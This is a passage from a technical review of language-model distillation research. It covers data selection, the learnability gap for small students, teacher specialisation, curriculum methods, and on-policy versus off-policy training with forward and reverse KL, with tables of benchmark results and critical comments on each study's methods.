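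Muennighoff and colleagues then trained the same model on other selections. With 1,000 random examples, it solved 11 AIME problems instead of 15. With all 59,000, it solved 16, but training took 394 GPU hours instead of 7. They conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity. Differences of one to four problems are weak evidence for this, although the model trained on random examples also scored 2.4 points lower on MATH-500.

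The team suspects that pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning and that fine-tuning only activated it. Gudibande and colleagues had explained the transfer of facts similarly. If so, a smaller model should gain less, because it has less ability to activate. Baral and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student gained only 3 points on MATH-500 from 594 R1 solutions, which fits this explanation, but its training also changed far fewer parameters, which may account for the small gain.

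### The learnability gap

In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied how the best training data depends on the student's size. They trained ten students with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, varying either the length of the solutions or the size of the teacher.

For length, two teachers of the same size wrote the solutions. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote long ones, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short ones. For teacher size, they compared Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, both of which write short solutions. They kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, so correctness could not explain the differences. The two gaps are

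Δ_long = P_long − P_short

Δ_large = P_large − P_small

where P is the student's average score on five mathematics benchmarks. A negative gap means that the student did better with the short solutions or the small teacher.

| Student | Long | Short | Δ_long | 72B teacher | 3B teacher | Δ_large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 | 16.9 | 20.4 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 | 32.2 | 33.0 | −0.8 |
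| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 | 48.9 | 42.3 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 | 52.9 | 49.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 | 59.5 | 53.0 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 | 16.5 | 18.5 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 | 32.8 | 31.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 | 25.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 |
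| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 | 57.6 | 53.3 | +4.3 |

All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better when trained on short solutions, and all five larger ones did better when trained on long solutions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 52.3% on MATH after training on short solutions and 41.6% after training on long ones. On GSM8K, it scored 71.7% with short solutions and 63.8% with long ones.

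The evidence that small students learn better from small teachers is weaker. Only the three students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer did better with the 3-billion-parameter teacher. The largest of these gaps, 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B, comes mostly from AMC, a competition set so small that one question is worth 2.5 points of the AMC score. That student got five more AMC questions right with the small teacher, which accounts for 2.5 points of the overall gap. With two other pairs of teachers, from the Llama and Gemma families, the gaps for small students were all under 3 points, and some favored the larger teacher.

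A stronger teacher helped these students surprisingly little. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 39.4 when trained on its own solutions and 39.7 when trained on those of a model 24 times larger.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Key Factors for Distilling Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a stronger teacher does not always make a better student. Magister and colleagues found in 2022 that the stronger of two teachers did. The 2025 study tested four teachers and seven students on seven mathematics and commonsense datasets. Stronger students gained from reasoning in finer steps, while weaker ones did better with simpler solutions. Chen, Sun and colleagues also found that the diversity and complexity of solutions can matter more than their accuracy.

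### Why long solutions are difficult for small students

Part of the damage comes from students that do not stop generating text. In an example from Li, Yue and colleagues, a small student trained on long solutions kept repeating its reasoning and never finished, while one trained on short solutions finished with a wrong answer. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 3,385 tokens per answer after training on long solutions and 576 after training on short ones.

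In the same study, the words whose probability rose most after training were words of style, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". Gudibande and colleagues' student models had likewise picked up ChatGPT's tone and layout before anything else.

*Skip-Thinking* (2025) offers an explanation based on the loss function, which averages the training signal over all the tokens in a batch. The few tokens that carry the central reasoning contribute little to this average, while phrases that introduce or summarise a step recur across solutions. A small student therefore learns the teacher's phrasing faster than its reasoning. For example, 60 tokens of essential reasoning make up 10% of a 600-token solution but less than 2% of a 3,400-token one. Shi and colleagues had found the same kind of problem when long rationales outweighed short labels.

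The limit depends on how much a student already knows about the subject as well as on its parameter count. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is specialised in mathematics, had a much smaller length gap than the general model of the same size. Models without instruction training had larger gaps than those with it.

The amount of data probably matters too. DeepSeek's smallest student has only 1.5 billion parameters and learned from R1's long solutions, yet DeepSeek says its distilled models outperformed the original models. That student trained on about 100 times as many samples as the MATH training set contains. A very small student may need that much data before long reasoning helps it more than short reasoning.

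### Mixing long and short solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of data, which they call Mix Distillation. Long solutions get a weight of α and short ones 1 − α, and the same weighting works for large and small teachers. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best value was α = 0.2, or one long solution for every four short ones. These are the average scores of the two 3-billion-parameter students:

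| Training data | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Long solutions from QwQ | 40.3 | 32.5 |
| Long solutions from the R1-distilled 32B model | 33.5 | 33.3 |
| Short solutions | 43.4 | 33.1 |
| Long and short, mixed | 45.9 | 35.1 |
| 72B and 3B teachers, mixed | 45.8 | 34.7 |

Mixing raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH by 3.7 points compared with training on short solutions, and its average score by 2.5 points. The researchers emphasise the gain of more than 8 points on MATH over training on long solutions, but a developer could simply have used short ones. The mixed student wrote about 1,250 tokens per answer, so it cost roughly twice as much to run as the one trained on short solutions.

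The training data and all five benchmarks cover mathematics. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test other skills, so it is unknown whether mixing helps or harms a student on unfamiliar tasks.

### What a student inherits from its teacher

A student's performance outside its training task can also depend on how its teacher was trained. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, studied teachers first specialised in a field. Many fields have plenty of questions with answers but few worked solutions, so the developer fine-tunes a model on the answers, has it write solutions, and trains a student on those solutions.

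Training on answers alone leaves the teacher's reasoning open, as Singh and colleagues also argue. The probability that the teacher reaches answer a to question q is a sum over all the lines of reasoning r that end in a:

p(a | q) = Σ_{r → a} p(r | q)

The training data does not favour careful derivations over shortcuts or empty reasoning, and how the developer trains the teacher influences which of these it writes.

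The researchers specialised Qwen3-8B in chemistry, physics and translation between English and eight other languages. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. Layer-selective tuning changes only the bottom 4 and top 16 layers and leaves the rest as they were. Each teacher then wrote solutions, and a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the ones that passed a quality filter. All the students got the same amount of data and the same full fine-tuning, so any difference between them came from the teachers' text. The table gives scores on the trained task and on five unrelated tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding:

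| Model | Chemistry | Unrelated | Physics | Unrelated | Translation | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 19.3 | 42.2 | 90.2 | 42.2 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Teacher, full tuning | 59.7 | 33.6 | 90.7 | 16.3 | 35.9 | 6.9 |
| Its student | 40.6 | 25.2 | 91.9 | 14.1 | 30.8 | 15.1 |
| Teacher, selected layers | 29.6 | 44.0 | 93.7 | 38.5 | 35.7 | 39.1 |
| Its student | 29.5 | 42.1 | 92.8 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 41.2 |

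Full fine-tuning passed the teacher's overfitting on to the student. The fully fine-tuned teacher was by far the best at the chemistry task, but both it and its student lost much of their general ability. The layer-selective teacher gained less in chemistry, and its student scored close to the original model on the unrelated tests.

Differences in the teachers' reasoning explain much of this. The original model wrote 2,476 words of reasoning per chemistry question. After full fine-tuning, only 8.9% of the teacher's attempts contained a complete block of reasoning, and those blocks averaged 233 words. With the layer-selective teacher, 92.5% of attempts contained a complete block, averaging 2,334 words. A student that learns from the fully tuned teacher therefore practises answering with little reasoning, which probably hurts it on harder mathematics and coding problems.

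Across 27 pairs of teacher and student scores, which also include teachers trained with LoRA, the rank correlation was 0.957. This figure overstates the link because some tests are easier than others for every model, but a statistical test that compares models only within a field still gave a p-value of 0.009. Inheritance also appeared when the teacher was Intern-S1-mini, a science model from another family.

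Tu and colleagues also controlled the trade-off directly by adding a KL penalty to the teacher's loss to keep the teacher close to the original model, much as Marek and colleagues did to prevent forgetting. In chemistry, raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.5 lowered the student's score on the trained task from 37.6 to 24.7 and raised its score on unrelated tests from 28.6 to 36.2.

A Qwen3-8B student scored 29.5 in chemistry and 42.1 on the unrelated tests when taught by the layer-selective 8-billion-parameter specialist, compared with 25.8 and 37.3 when taught by the untuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. This shows the value of specialising a teacher but shows little about the effect of its size, because the larger teacher had not trained on the chemistry data and scored only 23.8 on the task itself. The researchers did specialise the 14-billion-parameter model, but they used it to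 teach a student of its own size.

That larger student is also an exception to the inheritance pattern. Its layer-selective teacher scored 48.9 on the unrelated tests, the same as the untuned model, but the student scored only 29.5. A student can lose general ability even when its teacher has kept it, because the student's own fine-tuning can cause forgetting.

### Choosing training data to suit the student

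If the best data depends on the student, a developer could measure the student first and select examples accordingly. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring the Curriculum*, score every solution with a formula that combines three quantities:

- Q, the quality of the solution, as judged by a separate model
- D, how difficult the student finds it, based on how much easier the text is to predict once the student has seen the question
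- C, the student's capability, from 0 to 1, based on the probability it gives to 100 high-quality solutions

The score interpolates between a rule for weak students and a rule for strong ones:

score = (1 − f(C)) · M_weak(Q, D) + f(C) · M_strong(Q, D), with f(C) = C² / (C² + (1 − C)²)

The weak rule gives harder examples higher scores if their quality is high enough, while the strong rule gives them slightly lower scores. Qwen2.5-3B has a capability of 0.41 on MATH, so the strong rule gets about a third of the weight. The student trains on the top-scoring eighth of the data, and the system recalculates the scores before each pass because difficulty and capability change as the student learns.

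Selecting the data gives large gains on the benchmarks used for training. Qwen2.5-3B scored 79.2% on GSM8K with the selected data and 71.0% with all of it. On MATH, it scored 69.0% and 11.4%. The 11.4% looks like a failed training run, because the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 31.4% with all the data, and Li, Yue and colleagues got 61.0% from the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning on short solutions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, selection raised the MATH score from 76.0% to 82.8%, a more believable estimate of the benefit.

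Huang and colleagues conclude that weak students gain most from hard examples. This seems to contradict the learnability gap, but the two groups measured different things. Huang and colleagues used solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are not reasoning models, so a "hard" solution is one that is difficult for the student to predict, and it need not be long. Their capability score does not follow model size either, as the 1-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.69 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral only 0.29.

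They also report a test on unfamiliar tasks. With their selection method, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 49.8% on ANLI and 70.4% on Date Understanding, compared with 35.4% and 61.8% when trained on all the data. But they do not say what Gemma trained on for this test. If it trained on solutions to ANLI and Date Understanding questions, the result shows that the method can select good data for new subjects, and doesn't measure how well the student handles tasks it was not trained on.

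In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead changed the data by adding problems that are too hard for the teacher. A filter that keeps only correct solutions discards these problems, although the student might learn most from them. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, failed to solve about 13% of the AIME 2025 problems in 64 attempts at each.

When the teacher fails a problem almost every time, the system finds the point in the first third of a failed solution where the teacher's uncertainty rises most sharply. It goes back one step, reveals the correct answer and has the teacher continue from there. Lee and colleagues found that a teacher given the answer may skip the reasoning, so a filter removes the most suspicious fifth of the solutions. The student trains first on ordinary solutions, then also on solutions written with the answer as a hint, and finally on the repaired ones as well. Without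 the filter, the largest student's AIME 2024 score fell from 54.0% to 42.1%.

The training data came from 919 earlier AIME problems, so AIME 2024 tests the skill the students practised and GPQA tests a different subject. The table compares the method with ordinary distillation that used as many attempts by the teacher. The scores are in per cent:

| Student | Test | Before training | Ordinary distillation | HEAL |
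|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 19.2 | 34.2 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GPQA | 40.3 | 42.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 | 7.9 | 22.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GPQA | 8.1 | 15.5 | 20.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 64.2 | 70.8 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GPQA | 56.1 | 57.7 | 60.4 |

The advantage over ordinary distillation was 7 to 20 points on AIME and 3 to 5 on GPQA. Some ability therefore carries over from mathematics to science, but the gain in science is much smaller. Qwen3-4B-Base may not have gained any scientific ability. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and this student stayed below that even after training. Its GPQA score probably rose because it learned to finish its answers in a valid form more often.

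GPQA is still close to the training data, because students answer both kinds of question by reasoning at length towards a single answer. Tu and colleagues also tested their students on unrelated tasks, which are further from the training data. They trained nine students on solutions from Qwen3-8B teachers specialised with full tuning, LoRA or layer-selective tuning, and none scored higher on the unrelated tasks than the original model's 42.2. A translation student whose teacher was trained with the highest KL penalty weight scored 43.7, slightly above the original model.

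## Whose text the student trains on, and whether it explains poor generalisation

Nearly all distilled students in 2022 and 2023 trained off-policy, on text that a larger model had written. Many researchers think this is why distilled students do badly on harder or unfamiliar problems. Their reasoning is that a student trained only on the teacher's solutions gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, is meant to fix this. In experiments from 2026, it improved some kinds of generalisation and made little difference to others.

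### How errors could build up

In off-policy training, the student learns to predict each token of a solution from the teacher's earlier tokens, but at test time it predicts from its own, mistakes included. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* that the student therefore never trains on the kind of flawed, half-finished solution it will produce, so it recovers poorly and its errors accumulate.

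Suppose a student slips at 1% of its steps and never recovers. Its chance of a clean solution after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, or 37% after 100 steps. If it repairs some of its slips, its chance of finishing with none left unrepaired is much better:

| Steps | No recovery | Repairs half its slips | Repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 8% | 61% |

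This calculation assumes a constant slip rate. If one mistake makes the next more likely, because the student is reading text unlike anything in its training data, the real figures are worse. However, the long solutions of reasoning models contain wrong attempts and corrections, so students that train on them see recoveries, though only from the teacher's mistakes. The short solutions that Ho, Magister and Fu's teams used probably contained very few recoveries.

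### Two sources of text and two directions of KL

Let pₙ and qₙ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token after the first n − 1 tokens of a solution y. The two objectives are

L_off = E_{y ~ teacher} [ Σₙ D(pₙ, qₙ) ]

L_on = E_{y ~ student} [ Σₙ D(pₙ, qₙ) ]

where E is the average over questions and solutions, and D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The only difference is who writes y. An off-policy developer can collect the text once and reuse it. On-policy training needs new solutions from the student throughout, and a teacher that returns probabilities for text it did not write, which a text-only API does not do.

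D is usually either forward KL, Σ p log(p/q), which the basic distillation loss uses, or reverse KL, Σ q log(q/p), which swaps the two models. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights by the student's probability, so it heavily penalises a student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

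Suppose the teacher thinks "cup" and "mug" are about equally good ways to finish a sentence and "river" is almost impossible:

| | cup | mug | river | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| Student B | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Student B does far better on forward KL, although it writes "river" one time in five. Student A does slightly better on reverse KL, although it almost never writes "mug". Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

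Forward KL also corrects omissions more strongly than reverse KL. The gradient for token v's logit is q(v) − p(v) with forward KL and q(v) · [log(q(v)/p(v)) − KL(q ‖ p)] with reverse KL. For "mug" in student A, these are −0.498 and −0.007. When a student gives a token almost no probability, the reverse KL gradient is close to zero, so training barely raises that probability.

Developers usually pair forward KL with the teacher's text and reverse KL with the student's. This is because forward KL over whole outputs breaks down into token-level forward KL on the teacher's text, and reverse KL into token-level reverse KL on the student's. A developer who has the full probabilities at each token can still combine either text with either direction.

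### GKD, MiniLLM and the 2025 recipe

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2023) presents Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD). Its loss is (1 − λ) · L_off + λ · L_on, where λ sets the share of text that the student writes. The divergence D can be forward KL, reverse KL or a mixture. In one experiment, the teacher was a Flan-T5 Large fine-tuned on GSM8K, which scored 20.5%. The student was the same model without that fine-tuning, which scored 14.4% before distillation. The distilled students beat the teacher, and the best ones trained entirely on their own text. The teacher and student were the same size, so the result is weak evidence about compressing a large model.

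In *MiniLLM* (2023), Gu, Dong, Wei and Huang proposed using reverse KL over whole outputs. A small student can't match everything a large teacher might write. They argue that forward KL makes the student write poor text because it spreads probability onto outputs the teacher would almost never produce. With reverse KL, the student concentrates on the teacher's main answers. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), forward and reverse KL lead to the same student only if it has enough capacity and training finds the best solution, which is rarely true of small students. A weakness of reverse KL is that it can stay low even when the student matches the teacher's less likely tokens badly.

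The method became popular after Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* appeared in 2025. That version estimates reverse KL from the sampled tokens alone. Each token the student writes gets a credit of log(p/q), and training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole attempt. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a mathematics model reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours, and that the method needs roughly a tenth of the computing of reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) gives a similar ratio for Qwen3, and describes how NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers to score the solutions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. Although the method needs less computing than reinforcement learning, fine-tuning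 on stored teacher text needs less still.

In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* (Ko, Abdali and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter student's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 44.4% to 51.5% with fine-tuning and to 54.4% with on-policy distillation, both using the same 7-billion-parameter teacher. With a different teacher, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, on-policy distillation lowered the average to 35.1%, partly because a few tokens dominate training. In the mathematics runs, the 1% of tokens with the most negative credit accounted for about 96% of the estimated size of the updates. Limiting that credit and choosing more carefully which tokens to train on raised the average to 57.1% with the first teacher and 47.0% with Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning.

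According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher offers abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training.

### Rankings under distribution shift

The clearest evidence that on-policy training helps a student handle unfamiliar data comes from search. A reranker orders documents by how well they answer a query. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) distilled a 4-billion-parameter reranker into one with about 1 billion parameters. They tested the smaller model on 9,861 queries of the kind it had trained on, and on MAIR, a collection of 126 retrieval tasks.

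In their method, the student samples complete rankings and the teacher scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. The table gives nDCG@6, which measures from 0 to 1 how close the top six places are to the ideal order:

| Training method | Familiar queries | 11 MAIR sets | All of MAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.697 | 0.712 | – |
| Offline, imitating the teacher's whole list | 0.761 | 0.721 | 0.656 |
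| Offline, imitating the teacher's pairwise preferences | 0.751 | 0.742 | 0.652 |
| On-policy, matching the teacher's probabilities (GKD) | 0.748 | 0.739 | 0.666 |
| On-policy, teacher's score as reward | 0.762 | 0.767 | 0.681 |

The reward method and offline imitation of whole lists performed equally well on familiar queries, but the reward method scored 4.6 points higher on the 11 MAIR sets. Plain GKD did no better on those sets than offline training on pairwise preferences, so training on its own rankings did not by itself give the student an advantage. A more direct test kept the teacher's reward but sampled the rankings from the teacher instead of the student, and the student's score fell from 0.767 to 0.736. Most of the comparisons used a single random seed, and Prabhakar and colleagues advise caution about small differences.

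Compounding errors can't explain these gains. The reranker scores each document, and putting the wrong one first doesn't change the other scores, whereas a wrong token changes the context for every later token. The student's rankings may help because the teacher then judges orderings that its own samples would rarely include.

### Reworked questions

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing to Refine*, tested distilled students on questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro had reworked. For example, a student that can work out 5 − 2 = 3 may fail when given the 3 and the 2 and asked for the starting number. They report that distilled models generalise worse than their teachers, and argue that this is because fine-tuning on fixed teacher outputs encourages students to memorise patterns.

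Their results on four held-out datasets are more encouraging. Ordinary fine-tuning on rationales raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 73.9% to 76.5% and Gemma-7B's from 48.8% to 53.6%. Even on a reversed version of GSM8K, Qwen improved from 75.1% to 78.5% and Gemma from 17.4% to 26.1%. A student can therefore do worse than its teacher on altered questions and still do better than before distillation. Each held-out set was similar to one of the training sets, so the shift was mild.

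On the eight tasks in the training mix, on-policy distillation beat fine-tuning on rationales, averaging 81.6% against 78.0% for Qwen and 65.4% against 54.7% for Gemma. The held-out comparison did not include on-policy distillation, so it does not show whether the source of the text caused the poor generalisation. Tan and colleagues got their best held-out averages, 82.3% for Qwen and 61.8% for Gemma, by training on ten kinds of probing question, such as what would happen if a premise changed, and then applying reinforcement learning. Because this changed both the questions and the training method, more varied questions could account for much of the gain.

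### Changing only the source of the text

Most comparisons of on-policy and off-policy methods change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the text, the KL direction and the learning rate separately and held everything else fixed. They distilled Llama models from 8 billion parameters to 1 billion and repeated the experiments with Qwen models. The tasks were medical reasoning, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They trained a separate teacher on each task, then trained each student for 150 steps, with three random seeds per setting.

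On-policy training, in which the student trains on its own text, had no consistent advantage on the tasks the students had practised. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Students trained with forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every setting, while those trained with reverse KL scored between 35% and 72%.

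Earlier work had also claimed that on-policy training causes less forgetting and sparser updates, meaning that it leaves more parameters almost unchanged. Here, both depended mainly on the learning rate:

| | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Average on seven unrelated benchmarks | changed by at most 1.3 points | fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points |
| Parameters almost unchanged | 85% to 90% | 52% to 60% |

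Training on the teacher's text gave updates at least as sparse as training on the student's own text in every matched comparison. In a finer test on Countdown, it caused slightly less forgetting at nearly every learning rate. With forward KL, students trained at the lower learning rate avoided most of the forgetting and did as well on the task. These results make it unlikely that training on the teacher's text caused the loss of general ability in Flan-T5.

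Piskorz and colleagues attribute the difference between forward and reverse KL to their gradients. The forward-KL gradient for each token stays between −1 and 1, so changing the training text changes the update only moderately. The reverse-KL gradient can become very large when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher gives almost none. They tested this by generating training text from blends of the student and teacher. On Countdown at the lower learning rate, accuracy with forward KL stayed above 80% and varied by only 5.2 points across the blends. Reverse KL did well when the text was close to the student's and badly when it was close to the teacher's.

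On other measures, the source of the text did make a difference:

- **Harder puzzles.** The students had trained on Countdown with three numbers. On puzzles with four, those that had trained on their own text scored 10% to 15% higher, with both KL directions. This is the result closest to what the compounding-error argument predicts.
- **Further training.** The advantage did not reliably last. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had trained on the teacher's text, although they had started near zero.
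- **Style.** When the teacher reasoned in Spanish, nearly every student switched to Spanish. Only those that trained on their own text with reverse KL mostly kept to English.
- **Longer solutions.** In the main tasks, the teacher's answers averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for errors to build up. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, the student's text with reverse KL gave the best score on MATH-500, but each setting had only one run.

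The KL direction also affected the variety of the students' answers. Given ten attempts at each three-number puzzle, students trained with forward KL solved more puzzles than reverse-KL students with similar single-attempt accuracy.

The experiments cover students with at most 1.5 billion parameters and solutions of at most 2,000 tokens. They show that training on the student's own text does not generally prevent forgetting at this scale, but they do not test whether it helps more with the very long solutions that reasoning models write.

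### Separating facts from skills

A student that gets a multi-step problem wrong may lack a fact or may not know how to combine the facts it has. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) introduces an artificial task that separates these two causes.

The facts were 25 lookup tables filled with random digits. Each table turns a pair of digits into a single digit, and a query applies a table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. No rule connects the entries, so a model can answer only if it has memorised them. The skill was combining seven such queries. In a chain, each step uses the previous result, as in ((a ∘ b) ∘ c) ∘ d. In a branching problem, such as (a ∘ b) ∘ (c ∘ d), the model must remember the result of the first branch while it computes the second.

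The student first learned 20 tables and how to solve chains. The researchers then trained three copies of it as teachers. One learned the other five tables, one learned branching problems, and one learned both. An unchanged copy served as the control. Each teacher trained a fresh copy of the starting student with reverse KL, on text the student generated itself.

Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.1% of problems whose branching patterns appeared in neither the teacher's training nor the distillation, while students of the control teacher solved 0.7%. Students of the teacher with the extra tables answered only 13.1% of single queries about those tables and 0.5% of chains that used them.

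To find out why, Tang and Yang varied the KL direction and the source of the text separately. Whether facts transferred depended on the direction. With the student's text, switching from reverse to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11.0% to 54.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.0% to 94.1% for Gemma-2-2B. With the teacher's text, forward KL reached almost the same scores, 54.1% and 93.0%. This is because a student that has never seen an entry gives the right digit little probability, so the gradient of reverse KL barely corrects it, just as it barely corrects the missing "mug" in student A.

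Forward KL did not cost the student any skill. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-4B, in per cent, after training on its own text. The new tables come from the teacher that had learned them, and the branching problems from the teacher that had learned those:

| Divergence | New tables | Branching problems |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Reverse KL | 10.9 | 76.8 |
| Forward KL | 54.1 | 76.4 |
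| Even mixture of the two (GKD) | 9.1 | 70.6 |
| Mixture weighted separately for each token (ToDi) | 64.3 | 86.4 |

In one printed solution, a student trained with forward KL looked up every fact correctly but worked through a branching problem from left to right, as if it were a chain. In another, a student trained with reverse KL followed the right format on a chain but looked up the wrong values. Together these could suggest a trade-off between getting the facts right and following the right procedure, but both students were trained on a teacher that had learned the extra tables and not branching, so the first student could not have learned the branching procedure from it.

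Students generally carried out the steps better when they trained on their own text than on the teacher's. With both forward and reverse KL, they gave higher probability to correct solutions of unfamiliar branching problems, and they were more accurate in three of four comparisons. This fits the argument about recovering from mistakes, although students also learned the skill from the teacher's text.

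On real questions, the researchers tested only the standard recipe, which trains on the student's own text with reverse KL. One teacher had memorised 809 questions and answers about events of 2026 and scored 84.6% on them, but its student scored 9.6%, down from 11.3% before training. A student trained by a mathematics teacher improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on 201 competition problems, a gain of 13 problems. The advice to use forward KL for facts therefore rests only on the experiments with random tables.

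Which text to train on depends on what the student is missing. If it lacks facts, forward KL on the teacher's text is better and takes less compute. If it has the facts but uses them badly, training on its own text can help, provided the developer can get the teacher's probabilities. Without those, the practical choice is fine-tuning on the teacher's text, which amounts to forward KL estimated from one sample.

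The early students also trained that way, so reverse KL can't explain why Gudibande and colleagues' models learned few facts from ChatGPT. A more likely cause is that the chat replies seldom repeated a fact. Tang and Yang's students could see each new table entry many times, because there were only 500 new entries and a single seven-step problem uses 28.

### Distillation that improved generalisation

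Two studies from 2025 report gains on test sets that the students had not trained on. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the students on one dataset each for mathematics, commonsense and instruction following, and tested them on 19 tasks without examples in the prompt. The smallest students' average scores were up to 10% higher than those of the same students fine-tuned without a teacher, and the largest gain on a single task was 22%. The 7-billion-parameter students gained only about 1.3%.

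That baseline is stricter than an untrained student, because both models train on the same task data, so the gain comes from the teacher alone. But most of the tests cover the same subject as the training data. The mathematics students, for example, trained on one collection of problems and were tested on benchmarks such as GSM8K and SVAMP.

Ramesh and colleagues compared reverse KL, GKD with half the training text generated by the student, and fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs. On average, the three did not differ significantly in mathematics or commonsense. In instruction following, reverse KL and GKD improved on the baseline, but fine-tuning on the teacher's outputs alone did not. The teacher's training on the task mattered more than its strength, and a teacher without that training could lower a student's performance by up to 40%.

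*Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) tested general ability more directly, with BBH. Its students learned to match their teachers' probabilities on 1.44 million examples from 1,060 tasks, with rationales written by OpenAI's Codex. Qwen-1.8B's score rose from 17.8% to 23.1% without the rationales and to 24.4% with them, while its 7-billion-parameter teacher scored 47.4%. Llama 2 students improved on their original scores by only about 5%, in relative terms, with rationales and by nothing on average without them. Do and colleagues tested every saved checkpoint on BBH and reported the best, which inflates the results.

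Part of Qwen's gain probably came from giving answers in the expected form. Its score rose from 9.2% to 51.2% on ordering adjectives, a task with two options, and from 10.8% to 32.0% on tracking three shuffled objects, which has three. Both final scores are about what guessing gives. The improvement on date questions, from 26.4% to 37.6%, is better evidence of reasoning, because guessing there gives about 17%.

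The two studies also differ from the early work in the teachers, tasks and baselines they used:

| Work | Teacher | Training data | Main tests | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 175 billion, text only | one task per student | the same task | prompting, or fine-tuning on answers |
| Fu and colleagues | code-davinci-002, five probabilities per token | 130,000 arithmetic solutions | arithmetic, BBH | the student before training |
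| Ramesh and colleagues | up to 14 billion, trained on the task, full probabilities | one dataset per subject | other sets, mostly in the same subject | the student fine-tuned without a teacher |
| Do and colleagues | 7 or 13 billion, full probabilities | 1.44 million examples from 1,060 tasks | BBH | the student before training |

Do and colleagues trained their student models on text that neither the students nor their teacher had written, so the students had no more practice at recovering from their own mistakes than Flan-T5 did. Their BBH scores still rose, whereas Flan-T5's collapsed after training on arithmetic alone. The starting models and learning rates also differed, but the variety of the training tasks is a more likely cause of the difference than the source of the text.
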